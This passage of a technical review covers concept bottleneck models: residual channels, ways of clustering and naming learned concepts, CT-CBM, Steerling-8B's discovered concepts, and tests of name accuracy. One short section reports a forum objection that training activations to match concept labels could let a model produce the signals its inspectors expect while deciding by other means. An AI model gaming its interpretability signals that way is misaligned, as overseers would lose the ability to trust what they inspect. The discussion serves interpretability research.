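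Training with the label loss alone gives the highest accuracy, but almost none of the resulting phrases fit the image, so accuracy again does not indicate whether the names are good. The orthogonality loss changes little. The alignment loss most improves how well the phrases describe the image. It also moves the learned concepts further from the class names, although they remain about twice as close to those names as the given phrases are.

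Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned concepts are about as interpretable as the given ones. The figures support this, but the given concepts set a low standard. GPT-4o was told to answer yes if a phrase had any relationship with the image, and it still rejected more than half of the phrases from both banks.

#### What the accuracy shows

HybridCBM's average accuracy over 11 datasets is 86.83%, compared with 86.84% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. With one labelled image per class, HybridCBM reaches 58.6%, compared with 52.3% for the probe. Res-CBM had a similar advantage on common objects.

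Another test varied the share of learned concepts, with 10 concepts per class. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets. The linear probe averaged 87.09% on the same datasets.

| Share of learned concepts | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given phrases selected by rule | 84.27 | 85.47 | 86.28 | 86.51 | 86.87 | 87.13 |
| Given phrases drawn at random | 82.88 | 85.28 | 86.30 | 86.62 | 86.82 | 87.13 |

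Careful selection of phrases raises accuracy by 1.4 points when no vectors are learned and by nothing when 40% are, so the learned vectors do make up for a poor list. But accuracy is highest when all the vectors are learned. On CUB, 10 concepts for each of 200 species makes 2,000 vectors, far more than the 768 dimensions of this version of CLIP, so the model should score close to the probe whatever the vectors mean.

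In one comparison, Liu and colleagues did use words in place of learned vectors. For each class, they sampled training images, captioned them with the translator, and used the captions as concepts. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. Because these captions describe sampled images rather than the learned vectors, the drop doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by translating the vectors into words. Measuring that would require replacing each learned vector with its translated phrase, the same swap as for Res-CBM.

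### Grouping photographs by their residual vectors

A person may find it easier to name a set of photographs than a vector. Clustering produces such sets in four steps:

1. Run the hybrid model on held-out photographs with the residual channel on and off, and keep the photographs whose predicted class changes. If the channel consists of extra dimensions beside the concepts, switch it off by setting each dimension to its average.
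2. Group the photographs by their residual vectors. K-means, the usual method, starts with k centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Show the photographs nearest each centre next to contrasting ones, which have similar concept scores but belong to another group.
4. Ask a person or a multimodal model what the first set has in common that the second lacks.

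The contrasting photographs matter because the photographs in a group may also share concepts that are already listed. Someone who sees only 20 waterthrushes beside streams could reasonably answer "small brown bird with a streaked breast". Seeing them next to 20 ovenbirds with the same wing and beak scores makes the water stand out.

No published study appears to have carried out all four steps on a residual channel, but some work covers parts of them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes close to the first step. Its residual channel has one value per class, and the paper measures how much each value varies across images. On small pictures of clothing, the values hardly varied for some classes that the concepts already identify, such as trousers, but varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts could not separate. On CelebA, a dataset of faces,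 the channel's single value was constant, so there was nothing to cluster.

The K-means clustering in the second step depends on the scale of the residual values. Multiplying one value by ten and dividing its weights in the final layer by ten leaves every prediction the same, but that value then dominates the distances between photographs, so K-means may form different groups. Clustering what the channel adds to each class's output avoids this, because the rescaling does not change those amounts. However, this can group photographs whose "waterthrush" output the channel raises by the same amount for different reasons, such as water in one and lighting in another. A second round of clustering within each group, using the image features, could separate them.

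The model of Marcou and colleagues may not need K-means, because it makes each of its 20 residual values binary, so each value already divides the photographs into two sets that a person could compare. Naming the values would also help users correct them. A user can correct a residual value just like a concept, and the model then updates whatever correlates with it, but the user can tell that a value is wrong only if they know what it stands for.

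The nearest tested procedure clusters concept scores rather than residual vectors. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied K-means to the concept scores of images from Places365, a dataset of scenes. For a random subset of the groups, it displayed the strongest concepts at the group's centre with randomly chosen images from the group. One group contained farming concepts and farm scenes. The displayed groups were judged by eye, so there is no count of how many groups made sense. Clustering concept scores is also easier than clustering residual vectors, because each score dimension already has a name that can help describe a group, while residual dimensions have no names.

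*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) gives a better idea of what unnamed groups may contain. It clustered the internal vectors of the language model BERT, compared the clusters with lists of known concepts, and examined those that matched nothing. Some were combinations of known concepts, such as singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Others had a clear meaning that the lists lacked, such as compound words. The rest were uninterpretable. Only the second kind would be missing concepts, so someone still has to examine each group that matches no listed concept.

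### Naming from the most active images

*Concepts from Representations* automates the naming of sparse autoencoder directions, but the same steps would work for a residual vector or a cluster.

1. Collect the 20 images on which a direction is most active.
2. Have a multimodal model (Llama 3.2) identify what each image shows and list the visual features that led to its answer. Then have it summarise the appearance in a paragraph that leaves out the class name.
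3. Give the 20 summaries to a language model (DeepSeek-V3), strongest activation first, and ask for ten phrases that describe what they share.
4. Have the language model rate each phrase from 1 to 10, and keep those that score above 6.

The rating prompt contains instructions to favor detailed, visible features that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as an unrelated background. The instructions also favor "subjective" features and discourage "objective evaluation", but the two adjectives were probably swapped by mistake. After the rating, a greedy search picks the phrases that together best rebuild the image vectors.

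The language model rates the phrase without seeing the images, so it can reject a direction that responds to the background only if the name mentions the background. In the bird task, the multimodal model summarises the bird's appearance and may leave out a stream. A direction that responds to water could then be named "brown bird with a streaked breast" and receive a high rating. If the summaries did mention the stream, the language model might reject "found near water" as background, even for a user who wants the classifier to consider habitat. Someone searching a residual channel should ask for a description of the whole scene and let a person decide which concepts are shortcuts.

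A wrong name does less harm here than in HybridCBM. The finished model discards the direction and scores each image with the phrase's own CLIP vector, so the score corresponds to the displayed phrase. In a hybrid model, water would stay in the residual, where a later round could find it.

#### Results

The method averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe, 85.72% for LaBo and 83.39% for Res-CBM. On CUB, it scored 84.80%, slightly above the probe.

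These figures are weak evidence for the names. The researchers let the model use at least 650 phrases to rebuild each image's 768-dimensional vector, so the rebuilt vector is probably almost the same as the original. The accuracy without any training labels also suggests this, at 69.73% for the rebuilt vectors and 69.69% for the originals. A comparison using the same selection method and number of phrases is more informative. Phrases named from images gave higher accuracy than both phrases that a language model wrote without seeing any images and common words from the dictionary database WordNet. Accuracy levelled off at about 300 phrases.

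Some names are still vague or odd. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three concepts for both a rooster and a Tibetan terrier. The terrier's top three also include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

The researchers also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Each volunteer saw ten images with the model's prediction and its top concepts, and judged whether the concepts were visible, whether they described the image, and whether they had a clear causal link to the prediction. The full method scored higher than LaBo and higher than a version without the rating step, and the differences were statistically significant. LaBo did better on food, however. The researchers suggest that the multimodal model struggled to describe a dish without naming it, while a language model can list ingredients and cooking methods from general knowledge.

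The volunteers saw only images that the models had classified correctly and did not see which images activated each concept. Their ratings therefore show that the phrases make sensible explanations, but not that they name what the original directions respond to.

### Testing a name on edited images

The images that most strongly activate a direction can suggest several names for it. If they all show brown birds beside grey streams, the direction may respond to the water, the colour grey or the bird. Changing one of these at a time can help show which it is. For example, someone could replace the stream with dry leaves, keep the bird unchanged, and check whether the activation falls.

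Stammer and colleagues gave this job to MAIA, an automated agent that runs experiments on a network before describing one of its parts. For each concept AnyBottle had selected, the agent could look up the 15 held-out images that activated it most, generate or edit images, and measure how strongly the concept responded and where. They instructed the agent to work out whether the response depended on shape, texture, colour, one part of an object or the surroundings. After at most 25 rounds of experiments, it had to give a short label, a description and its confidence.

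The agent's instructions allowed it to answer without editing any images if the examples seemed decisive. To save space, its main prompt contained a written summary of the top four images instead of the images themselves.

The agent can give a concept a name that is too specific. It labelled one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but Stammer and colleagues found that the concept also responded to handles that more plausibly belonged to chainsaws. The concept consistently picked out a mechanical part with a handle. Imagenette has classes for both petrol pumps and chainsaws, so a user who trusted the name would misread the evidence for either class.

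Stammer and colleagues propose that a person should check every name, ideally in an interactive tool. They argue that this is practical because AnyBottle keeps only a few dozen of the autoencoder's directions. They did not do this check themselves, and they list verifying the agent's names as future work. A few dozen is also the best case. A reviewer who looks at 20 active and 20 contrasting images per concept would need to look at 1,360 images for the 34 Imagenette concepts and 17,880 for the 447 skin lesion concepts. Names matter most for skin lesions, and reviewing them requires medical training. One of the skin lesion concepts was "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which a dermatologist would probably not want a diagnosis to depend on.

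### Human review

A useful display would show the reviewer not only the images that activate the candidate most strongly, with the active region marked, but also some that activate it moderately and contrasting images with similar concept scores. It would also list the classes the candidate favours and the existing concepts it most resembles. The reviewer should write a name before seeing the automatic one, because a plausible suggestion is hard to ignore. The reviewer then has five possible decisions.

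| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The name fits the active images and not the contrasting ones | "Found near water", with streams in one set and dry ground in the other |
| Rename | The images share a property that the name misses | "High-pitched in the trees" becomes "perched on a branch" |
| Split | The images show two unrelated properties | Half show water and half show an overexposed sky |
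| Merge | Another concept already covers the property | "Rippled water" joins "surface of a stream" |
| Reject | The images share nothing, or share a shortcut | All the images carry one photographer's watermark |

When a reviewer splits a candidate, each half returns to review as a new candidate with its own images. Software that groups similar candidates makes merging easier. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool that clusters concepts extracted from different classes, such as "snow background" for huskies and "snowy background" for wolves, and lets users choose the clustering method and its settings. Merging should come before rejection, because a reviewer who rejected snow only for huskies would leave the same shortcut in place for wolves.

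A user study of the post-hoc model by Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggests that people can make good decisions about concepts that already have names. Participants edited the concept layer to remove misleading links, like the earlier one between dogs and tables. According to a summary by appliedAI, a German AI institute, average performance improved for all 30 participants. Naming an unlabelled group of images is harder, because the reviewer has to work out what the concept is before deciding whether the model should use it.

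An accepted concept enters the concept bank as the text vector of its name. If CLIP does not recognise the name well enough, someone trains a linear classifier for the concept on labelled images instead. For networks without a text encoder, *Concepts from Representations* suggests a less laborious method, in which a language model reads captions of the images and decides which ones contain the concept. This works only if the captions mention the concept, and a caption about a bird's plumage may not mention water.

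If one photograph in 20 shows water, a random sample of 200 to label will contain only about ten that do, so it helps to add photographs on which the candidate scored high. But most of those will show waterthrushes, because the residual learned to separate species. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise the waterthrush rather than water, even though its score is labelled "found near water". The sample should therefore include ovenbirds beside streams and waterthrushes on dry ground, even if someone has to search for them.

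## How are missing concepts found in text classifiers and language models?

When the training examples are text, a language model can read them and list candidate concepts directly. CT-CBM uses this to add a concept layer to a trained text classifier. It includes a residual channel to help with the search for concepts, then removes it at the end. Steerling-8B, a language model, learned about 100,000 unnamed concepts during training, alongside about 33,000 supervised ones.

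### CT-CBM: a temporary residual channel

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a classifier that already sorts texts, for example film synopses by genre. It turns each text into a feature vector f, and this part of the classifier stays fixed. They then build a candidate bank in three steps:

1. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, reads each text and lists its main topics in a few words.
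2. A clustering algorithm groups topics with similar meanings, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature".
3. Gemma reads the 15 topics nearest the centre of each group and names what they have in common, in this case "supernatural entities".

This method needs one reading per text, whereas C3M, one of the methods it is compared with, needs a separate judgement for every pair of text and concept.

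The first prompt asks only for main topics, which limits the kinds of concept the search can find. Topics are enough for identifying film genres, but a classifier of film reviews might depend on sarcasm or the word "not", which few readers would list as topics. All five datasets in the experiments classify texts largely by subject.

#### Which concept enters next

Each candidate concept gets a vector v, the mean features of the texts that contain it minus the mean features of those that don't. The concept's score is its importance multiplied by its identifiability.

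Importance measures how much the original classifier relies on the concept's direction, v. A technique called integrated gradients gradually changes the features from those of an empty text to those of the real one, and divides the resulting change in the classifier's output for the correct class among the features. If g is the list of these contributions for a text, the concept's importance is the average of |v·g| over the training texts.

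Identifiability measures how well the features reveal the concept. The method predicts that a held-out text contains the concept if v·f is above the median, then scores these predictions against the labels using F1. This score combines precision, the share of texts predicted to contain the concept that do contain it, with recall, the share of texts containing the concept that the method correctly identifies.

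The median threshold puts rare concepts at a disadvantage because the rule always predicts the concept for half the texts. If a share p of the texts contains the concept, with p at most one half, and v·f ranks those texts above all the others, the F1 score is 4p/(1 + 2p). This is 0.67 for a concept in a quarter of the texts but only 0.18 for one in every 20. A rare concept could therefore enter late even if the features identify it perfectly and a small class depends on it.

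To choose the first concepts, Bhan and colleagues group candidates that tend to occur in the same texts. They take the highest-scoring candidates from different groups until at least 99% of the training texts contain at least one selected concept. Later rounds again take concepts from each group, which makes near-duplicates less likely.

#### What the residual channel does

In each round, Bhan and colleagues train one model with the concepts alone and another that also has a residual channel, a direct link from the features to the output, as in the hybrid post-hoc model. They stop when the concept-only model reaches at least 95% of the hybrid's accuracy, and the final model omits the residual channel.

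CT-CBM uses the channel to decide when to stop the search, but not to choose the next concept. It chooses concepts by importance and identifiability, which come from the original classifier and so don't change as the list grows. OpenCBM and AnyBottle instead compare each candidate with the current remainder. CT-CBM could therefore add another horror concept first even if the film model already covered horror well and lacked only concepts for courtroom dramas.

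Bhan and colleagues also expect the link to reduce leakage, because it can carry information that would otherwise distort the concept scores. That would help only if the final model keeps the concept layer trained alongside the link, so it would not help a concept-only model trained separately.

#### Accuracy, detection and completeness

The table gives the results for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both concept methods used the same concept bank, which combined human concepts with proposals from ChatGPT. Gemma labelled the texts, and detection is the F1 score between the model's concept predictions and Gemma's labels. Accuracy and detection are in percent.

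| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CT-CBM | Detection, CT-CBM | Detection, C3M | Concepts, CT-CBM | Concepts, C3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | 91.0 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 12 | 41 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries | 99.4 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 18 | 63 |
| Ledgar, contract clauses | 95.6 | 96.1 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 13 | 78 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 15 | 57 |
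| Film genres | 91.7 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 14 | 68 |

C3M's accuracy is within about one point of CT-CBM's on every dataset, so the main gain is a much shorter list of concepts. CB-LLM, a third method that takes its concepts from ChatGPT, used as many concepts as C3M and had detection scores between 29% and 56%. Results with the larger model DeBERTa follow the same pattern.

Some of CT-CBM's advantage in detection comes from choosing concepts partly for how easy they are to detect, while C3M's average includes the difficult ones. The labels come from Gemma, a language model, so the detection score measures agreement with Gemma rather than with human readers.

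On medical abstracts, the loop stopped with accuracy six points below the original classifier's and most of the concept bank unused. If the hybrid had matched the original's 62.7%, the concepts would have needed 59.6% to pass the test. The hybrid must therefore have been less accurate than the original, unless accuracy was quite different on the texts used for the test. A weak hybrid lowers the accuracy needed to pass, so the concept list looks complete too early. The hybrid's training may have limited its accuracy, as with the hybrid post-hoc model on CIFAR-100.

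Replacing the importance score with random numbers made little difference to accuracy or list length. Over ten runs, the random versions averaged 90.5% accuracy with 13.5 concepts on AG News and 91.7% with 14.1 concepts on film genres. The importance score did help detection, most clearly on DBpedia, where the random versions averaged 78.6%. The random words and directions in earlier experiments also gave good accuracy, but with much longer lists.

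Leakage could explain why so few concepts are enough. AG News has four classes, so a linear classifier needs only three numbers per text to separate them, and 12 continuous scores could carry those numbers whatever the concepts are called. With Gemma's own concept bank, CT-CBM reached 91.1% on AG News although concept detection was only 52.1%, so the scores predicted the class much better than they matched the concept labels. Noisy labels may account for part of the difference.

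An example from Bhan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they changed the word "stock" to "man" in a business story, the model reclassified the story as sport, and its strongest concept changed from "financial terms related to money" to "acronyms and initials", although "man" is neither. They call this a concept misunderstanding. The score for "acronyms and initials" may respond to sports stories in general, perhaps because they often contain the initials of teams and leagues.

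Correcting four concept scores per text by hand still improved accuracy a little, from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres.

### Language models that propose concepts without a residual channel

According to Bhan and colleagues, in the Text Bottleneck Model (2023) a linear classifier predicts from the current concepts, and GPT-4 proposes new ones, focusing on the texts that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if several misclassified synopses describe court cases, GPT-4 can suggest "legal proceedings". GPT-4 also determines which concepts each text contains, even after training. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced CB-LLM, reports that the method was limited to 250 texts per dataset because it needed several GPT-4 queries per text.

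Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, treat the choice of concepts as a problem of statistical inference. Their method, BC-LLM, repeatedly removes a concept from the list and prompts a language model for replacements. The language model's proposals serve as a prior, a starting judgement of which concepts are plausible. BC-LLM then accepts or rejects a replacement depending on how well the new list predicts the labels. Acceptance is partly random, so the search can move away from a poor early choice. The search also produces many plausible lists instead of one, which shows how certain each concept is. For BC-LLM, the evidence that a concept is missing is that swapping it in improves the predictions made from the other concepts.

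Errors alone don't distinguish a missing concept from an unpredictable label. If annotators assigned a tenth of the genres at random, those synopses would keep appearing among the mistakes, and GPT-4 could keep generating false explanations for them. A hybrid model can't predict random labels on new texts, so they don't widen the gap between the two models in CT-CBM, which is an advantage of using the residual channel as a stopping rule. However, the gap is a single number, and the misclassified texts give a language model more information about what is missing. CT-CBM could combine the two approaches by having Gemma read the texts that only the hybrid classifies correctly.

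### Steerling-8B: 100,000 discovered concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It learns by filling in masked tokens, which are words or parts of words. Like other language models, it computes a vector h, called the hidden state, from which a linear output layer predicts each token. Before the output layer, a concept module rewrites this vector as a sum. Madsen and colleagues give the formula

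h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ comes from the supervised concepts, û comes from the discovered ones, and ε = h − k̂ − û is whatever they leave over. Each concept has a score between 0 and 1 and a learned vector. With kᵢ and Kᵢ for the supervised concepts and uⱼ and Uⱼ for the discovered ones,

k̂ = Σ kᵢ·Kᵢ and û = Σ uⱼ·Uⱼ

If W_y is the output layer's weight vector for token y, the score for that token is

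ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A supervised concept then contributes kᵢ·(Kᵢ·W_y) to the score of token y. For example, a concept for sport could add 2 to the score of "goal" and subtract 1 from the score of "verdict".

The image generators of Ismail and colleagues had one vector for everything outside the concept list. Steerling-8B divides that content among about 100,000 vectors, each of which might have a recognisable meaning. In effect, it has two residual channels, û and ε, and only û is made up of parts that someone could name.

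#### The supervised concepts

Guide Labs built its library of supervised concepts with a system called Atlas, which resembles the first steps of CT-CBM on a far larger scale. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and a clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs then removed incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. About 130 of these cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, and the others describe the content of a text. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts.

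The labels apply to passages, so they don't show which token expresses a concept. The training loss combines the scores of the masked tokens in a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − Π(1 − kᵢ)

where the product runs over those tokens. A single high score is therefore enough to match a positive label.

#### Training the discovered part

For each masked token, the discovered part has a target. Let k̂* be the sum of the vectors of the concepts that the labels mark as present. The target is

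û* = h − k̂*

and training lowers the squared distance between û and û*. This resembles sequential training, except that the remainder is part of the hidden state rather than an error in the output.

Labelling mistakes affect this target. If the labelling model fails to label a football report as sport, the sport vector is not subtracted and the discovered part learns to supply it. The equations also appear to apply a passage's labels to every token. In a passage about databases, they would then subtract the database vector even at a word such as "the", where h may contain little of it, so the target there would include a negative copy of a known concept.

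An independence loss discourages copies of known concepts by penalising covariance between k̂ and û across tokens. It resembles the decorrelation loss from the image experiments and adjusts only the discovered part. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear, so removing linear dependence separates the two parts' contributions to each token. Nonlinear copies could still remain, as they did on CIFAR-100.

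Early in training, the output layer receives k̂* and û* in place of the model's own estimates. This protects the layer from unreliable scores and makes it harder for the model to reduce its token-prediction loss by encoding extra information in the supervised concepts. The share of these substitutions then falls, with a planned minimum of one half. In the last third of pretraining, the measured dependence between the two parts rose sharply, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and fewer substitutions. They added a training stage on 150 billion tokens to try to correct it.

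To save memory, Steerling-8B stores the discovered vectors as the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256, so all of the vectors, and every possible û, lie in the same 256-dimensional space. The hidden state has about 16 times as many dimensions, judging by the memory saved. Anything outside the 256-dimensional space that the supervised concepts miss has to go into ε, even if it has a clear meaning. Many different sets of discovered scores can also produce the same û, so the output alone doesn't determine which discovered concepts were responsible.

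#### Naming the discovered concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple naming method. It multiplies a discovered vector by the output layer's weights and lists the tokens whose scores the vector raises most. If the tokens share a theme, that theme becomes the name. The examples include:

- British spelling
- the word "you" in six languages
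- numbers written as words instead of digits
- typing errors
- broken Unicode, meaning garbled characters from text-encoding faults

These are plausible missing concepts because the supervised library consists almost entirely of topics, while most of these examples concern the form of a text. A topic list would probably omit British spelling, even though a language model needs that concept to choose between "colour" and "color".

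The method identifies how a vector affects the output, but not what makes its score rise. A vector that promotes British spellings might score high on any text about London, even one written by an American. In the image methods, people or models usually named a direction from the examples that activated it most, which doesn't show how the direction affects the output. Using both kinds of evidence would give a more reliable name, especially where they disagree.

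Guide Labs also compared the discovered concepts with the supervised ones. A coherence score computed from the model's vectors was mostly between 0.35 and 0.45 for supervised concepts and between 0.20 and 0.30 for discovered ones. A language model rated both groups about equally, mostly 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness. The company concludes that the discovered concepts are not filler. But the ratings were based on each concept's proposed label as well as its top tokens, and a fluent label can make loosely related tokens seem coherent.

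Guide Labs also plotted the vectors on a two-dimensional map, where the supervised and discovered concepts occupy different regions. This is weak evidence that their meanings differ, because the separation could have two other causes. The independence loss pushes the two parts apart, and the 256-dimensional limit applies only to the discovered vectors.

#### The human study

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts, but only those in the supervised library. For each concept, they collected the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, ranked by their frequency in those passages divided by their frequency in all passages. This evidence came from the labelled corpus, not from Steerling-8B's scores or vectors.

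In the first phase, nine people saw only the words for 100 concepts. They proposed names and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. The average rating was 3.5 out of 5. They gave 55% of the word lists a 4 or 5, and 17% a 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
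| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than the human ones, perhaps because the language model that wrote them had read 50 to 100 tags per concept, while the people had only a list of words. The gap between the real names and the two kinds of wrong name shows that the raters could tell a good name from a merely related one.

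The same test would work for discovered concepts. Researchers could collect words from the passages where a discovered concept scores highest, ask people to name the concept, and compare their names with those taken from the vector. Until someone does this, the human results support Atlas as a source of supervised concepts but provide little evidence about the other 100,000.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

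A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects to training a model's activations to match concept labels. Its author calls this an example of "the most forbidden technique", a phrase for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to produce the expected signals while making its decisions in some other way. The author asked interpretability researchers for comments and invited corrections.

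Guide Labs can reply that the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output. The supervised vectors are part of the sum passed to the output layer, and every token score divides exactly into contributions from the concepts and the residual. An ordinary probe, trained to detect a concept from the hidden state, has no such connection to the prediction.

But the exact division is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Since ε = h − k̂ − û, the sum k̂ + û + ε equals h even for meaningless concepts. Suppose the hidden state gives "goal" a score of 5, with 2 from sport, 1 from discovered concepts and 2 from the residual. Replacing the vector for sport with an arbitrary one that contributes −3 would raise the residual's contribution to 7 and leave the score at 5. Changing a concept's score affects the output only if ε keeps its old value.

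Madsen and colleagues also discourage the output layer from ignoring the concept vectors. During training, they randomly drop parts of ε and often replace the model's own scores with the labelled concepts. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model, supervised and discovered concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. This figure doesn't separate the two groups, so the supervised share could be much smaller.

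The earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) sent only k̂ + û to the output layer, which guaranteed that every prediction went through a concept. Madsen and colleagues kept ε in the final design because removing it reduced capability too much. Even without ε, the unnamed vectors in û could account for most of the decision.

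The supervised vectors also tend to promote words that fit their names. A language model rated this match 3.8 out of 5 on average for a sample of concepts. No loss directly requires the match, so it is some evidence that the concepts influence what the model writes. But the vectors can have side effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", the model became less likely to write about publishing but more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints". They now suppress only the words that a concept promotes.

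Steering is a more direct test. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers while the model generated text. A language model then rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. The table gives average ratings, on scales from 0 to 2, for 72 random concepts in a checkpoint from late in pretraining.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
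|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The vectors clearly influence what the model writes, although a prompt has nearly as much effect and gives better text. Researchers can also steer ordinary language models by adding vectors found after training, so the result doesn't establish that a concept's score affects the output in normal use. It shows only that the concept's vector can change the output.

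For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, the score stayed near zero however strongly the vector was added, so the part of the model that detects the concept does not respond to the vector meant to represent it. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during pretraining and added a dedicated steering phase to the later training stage.

Guide Labs produced all of these measurements. An outside researcher could test the objection by setting one supervised score to zero on ordinary text while holding ε and the other scores fixed. If removing "sport" makes "goal" and "team" much less likely in football reports, and removing a random concept of similar size does not, then "sport" contributes to the prediction as its label suggests.

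## How can one tell whether a proposed name is right?

A search for the nearest phrase always returns one, even if no phrase fits. Among 2,000 phrases pointing in unrelated directions, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.15 with a random 512-dimensional vector. Shang and colleagues also pull their vectors towards words during training, so a close match is partly a result of the loss. A fairer comparison would be to train the same number of vectors on shuffled labels and measure how close their nearest words are.

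Naming a direction "found near water" can involve three separate claims:

- The direction makes the model's predictions more accurate.
- Its score is high when a photograph shows water and low when it doesn't.
- The model predicts "waterthrush" partly because the photograph shows water.

Accuracy can support only the claim about usefulness. In a model that keeps its learned vectors, swapping all their names would not change the accuracy.

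### A useful concept with the wrong name

Suppose a search adds a direction whose nearest phrase is "found near water", but the direction responds to grey backgrounds. Most streams in the photographs are grey, but so are some gravel paths, and a few pools look green because they reflect leaves. The table gives invented counts for 100 photographs of each warbler.

| Photographs | Number | With a high score |
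|---|---|---|
| Waterthrush, water visible | 80 | 70 |
| Waterthrush, no water | 20 | 20 |
| Ovenbird, water visible | 10 | 0 |
| Ovenbird, no water | 90 | 10 |

A rule that predicts "waterthrush" whenever the score is high is right for 180 of the 200 photographs, or 90%. The same rule applied to perfect labels for water is right for 170, or 85%. The direction therefore predicts "waterthrush" more accurately than the concept it is named after, and a search guided by accuracy would select it.

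The name "water" fits the score across all the photographs, but not within either species. Overall, the score is high for 78% of the photographs with water and 27% of those without. Within each species, it is high less often when water is present: for waterthrushes, in 88% of the photographs with water and all of those without, and for ovenbirds, in 0% of those with water and 11% of those without. The overall match arises only because water and grey are both more common in photographs of waterthrushes.

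### Deleting known concepts and searching for them

One can test a naming method by deleting some concepts from a complete list, running the search, and checking whether it finds the deleted concepts. The correct answers are known in advance.

Marcou and colleagues shortened the concept lists of two datasets that would suit this test. For CUB, they kept 22 of 112 concepts, which cover bill shape, length and colour, head and tail patterns, breast colour and wing shape. For AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, they kept 9 of 85: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. They left the discovery of missing concepts to future work, and no published study appears to have scored a naming method on either shortened list.

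If a test deletes known concepts and checks whether a search recovers them, a fair score would count only the deleted concepts that improve predictions when added to the remaining ones. Marcou and colleagues mention breast colour and underparts colour, both on the CUB list, as attributes that may depend strongly on each other. When underparts colour is deleted and breast colour is kept, underparts colour may add little to the predictions, so a search that fails to return it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

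The labels in both datasets also describe species rather than individual photographs. If the labels mark chimpanzees as jungle animals, a direction that only recognises chimpanzees will partly match "jungle", and the method will seem to have recovered the concept. On CUB, the original annotations of individual photographs would give a stricter test. Some of the deleted animal concepts, such as "smelly", cannot be seen in a photograph, so a method that recovered all 76 would be suspicious.

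Artificial images avoid some of these problems. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses pictures of robots and leaves foot shape off the concept list. Three kinds of model had room for extra information and so could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none beat an ordinary network, even when the listed concepts were corrected perfectly.

In the concept embedding model, a probe trained on robots with new types of feet recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, so the missing information was present. But a probe trained on the familiar types was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. A direction that tracks foot shape on the training robots could therefore be named correctly and still give the wrong foot shape for new types of feet. A recovery test should include examples of the deleted concept that look different from those in training.

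### Replacing the concepts with random ones

Random controls test whether the choice of concepts matters. The researcher replaces the discovered concepts with the same number of random words or directions, retrains the final layer, and repeats this with several random sets. The results give baselines for an arbitrary vocabulary (random words) and for extra dimensions alone (random directions). In earlier experiments, large random sets did about as well as chosen ones, while small random sets did much worse.

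In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried especially implausible concepts. One list contained strings of random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe.

Tapli and colleagues call the cause the linearity problem. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear classifier, so they conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept set. That is true only of long lists, since a list with fewer concepts than there are feature dimensions still restricts the classifier. For ImageNet100, one of their lists had 4,751 relevant concepts and the other had 2,500 random strings. Both were longer than the image network's 2,048 feature dimensions,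 so they imposed almost no restriction. The result is weaker evidence about methods that add only 10 or 30 concepts.

#### A non-linear concept layer

One proposed remedy is to compute the concept scores with a small neural network that has a non-linear step in the middle. The network learns to reproduce the scores that a vision-language model gives each image. A linear layer then predicts the class from the network's scores. With this design, random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

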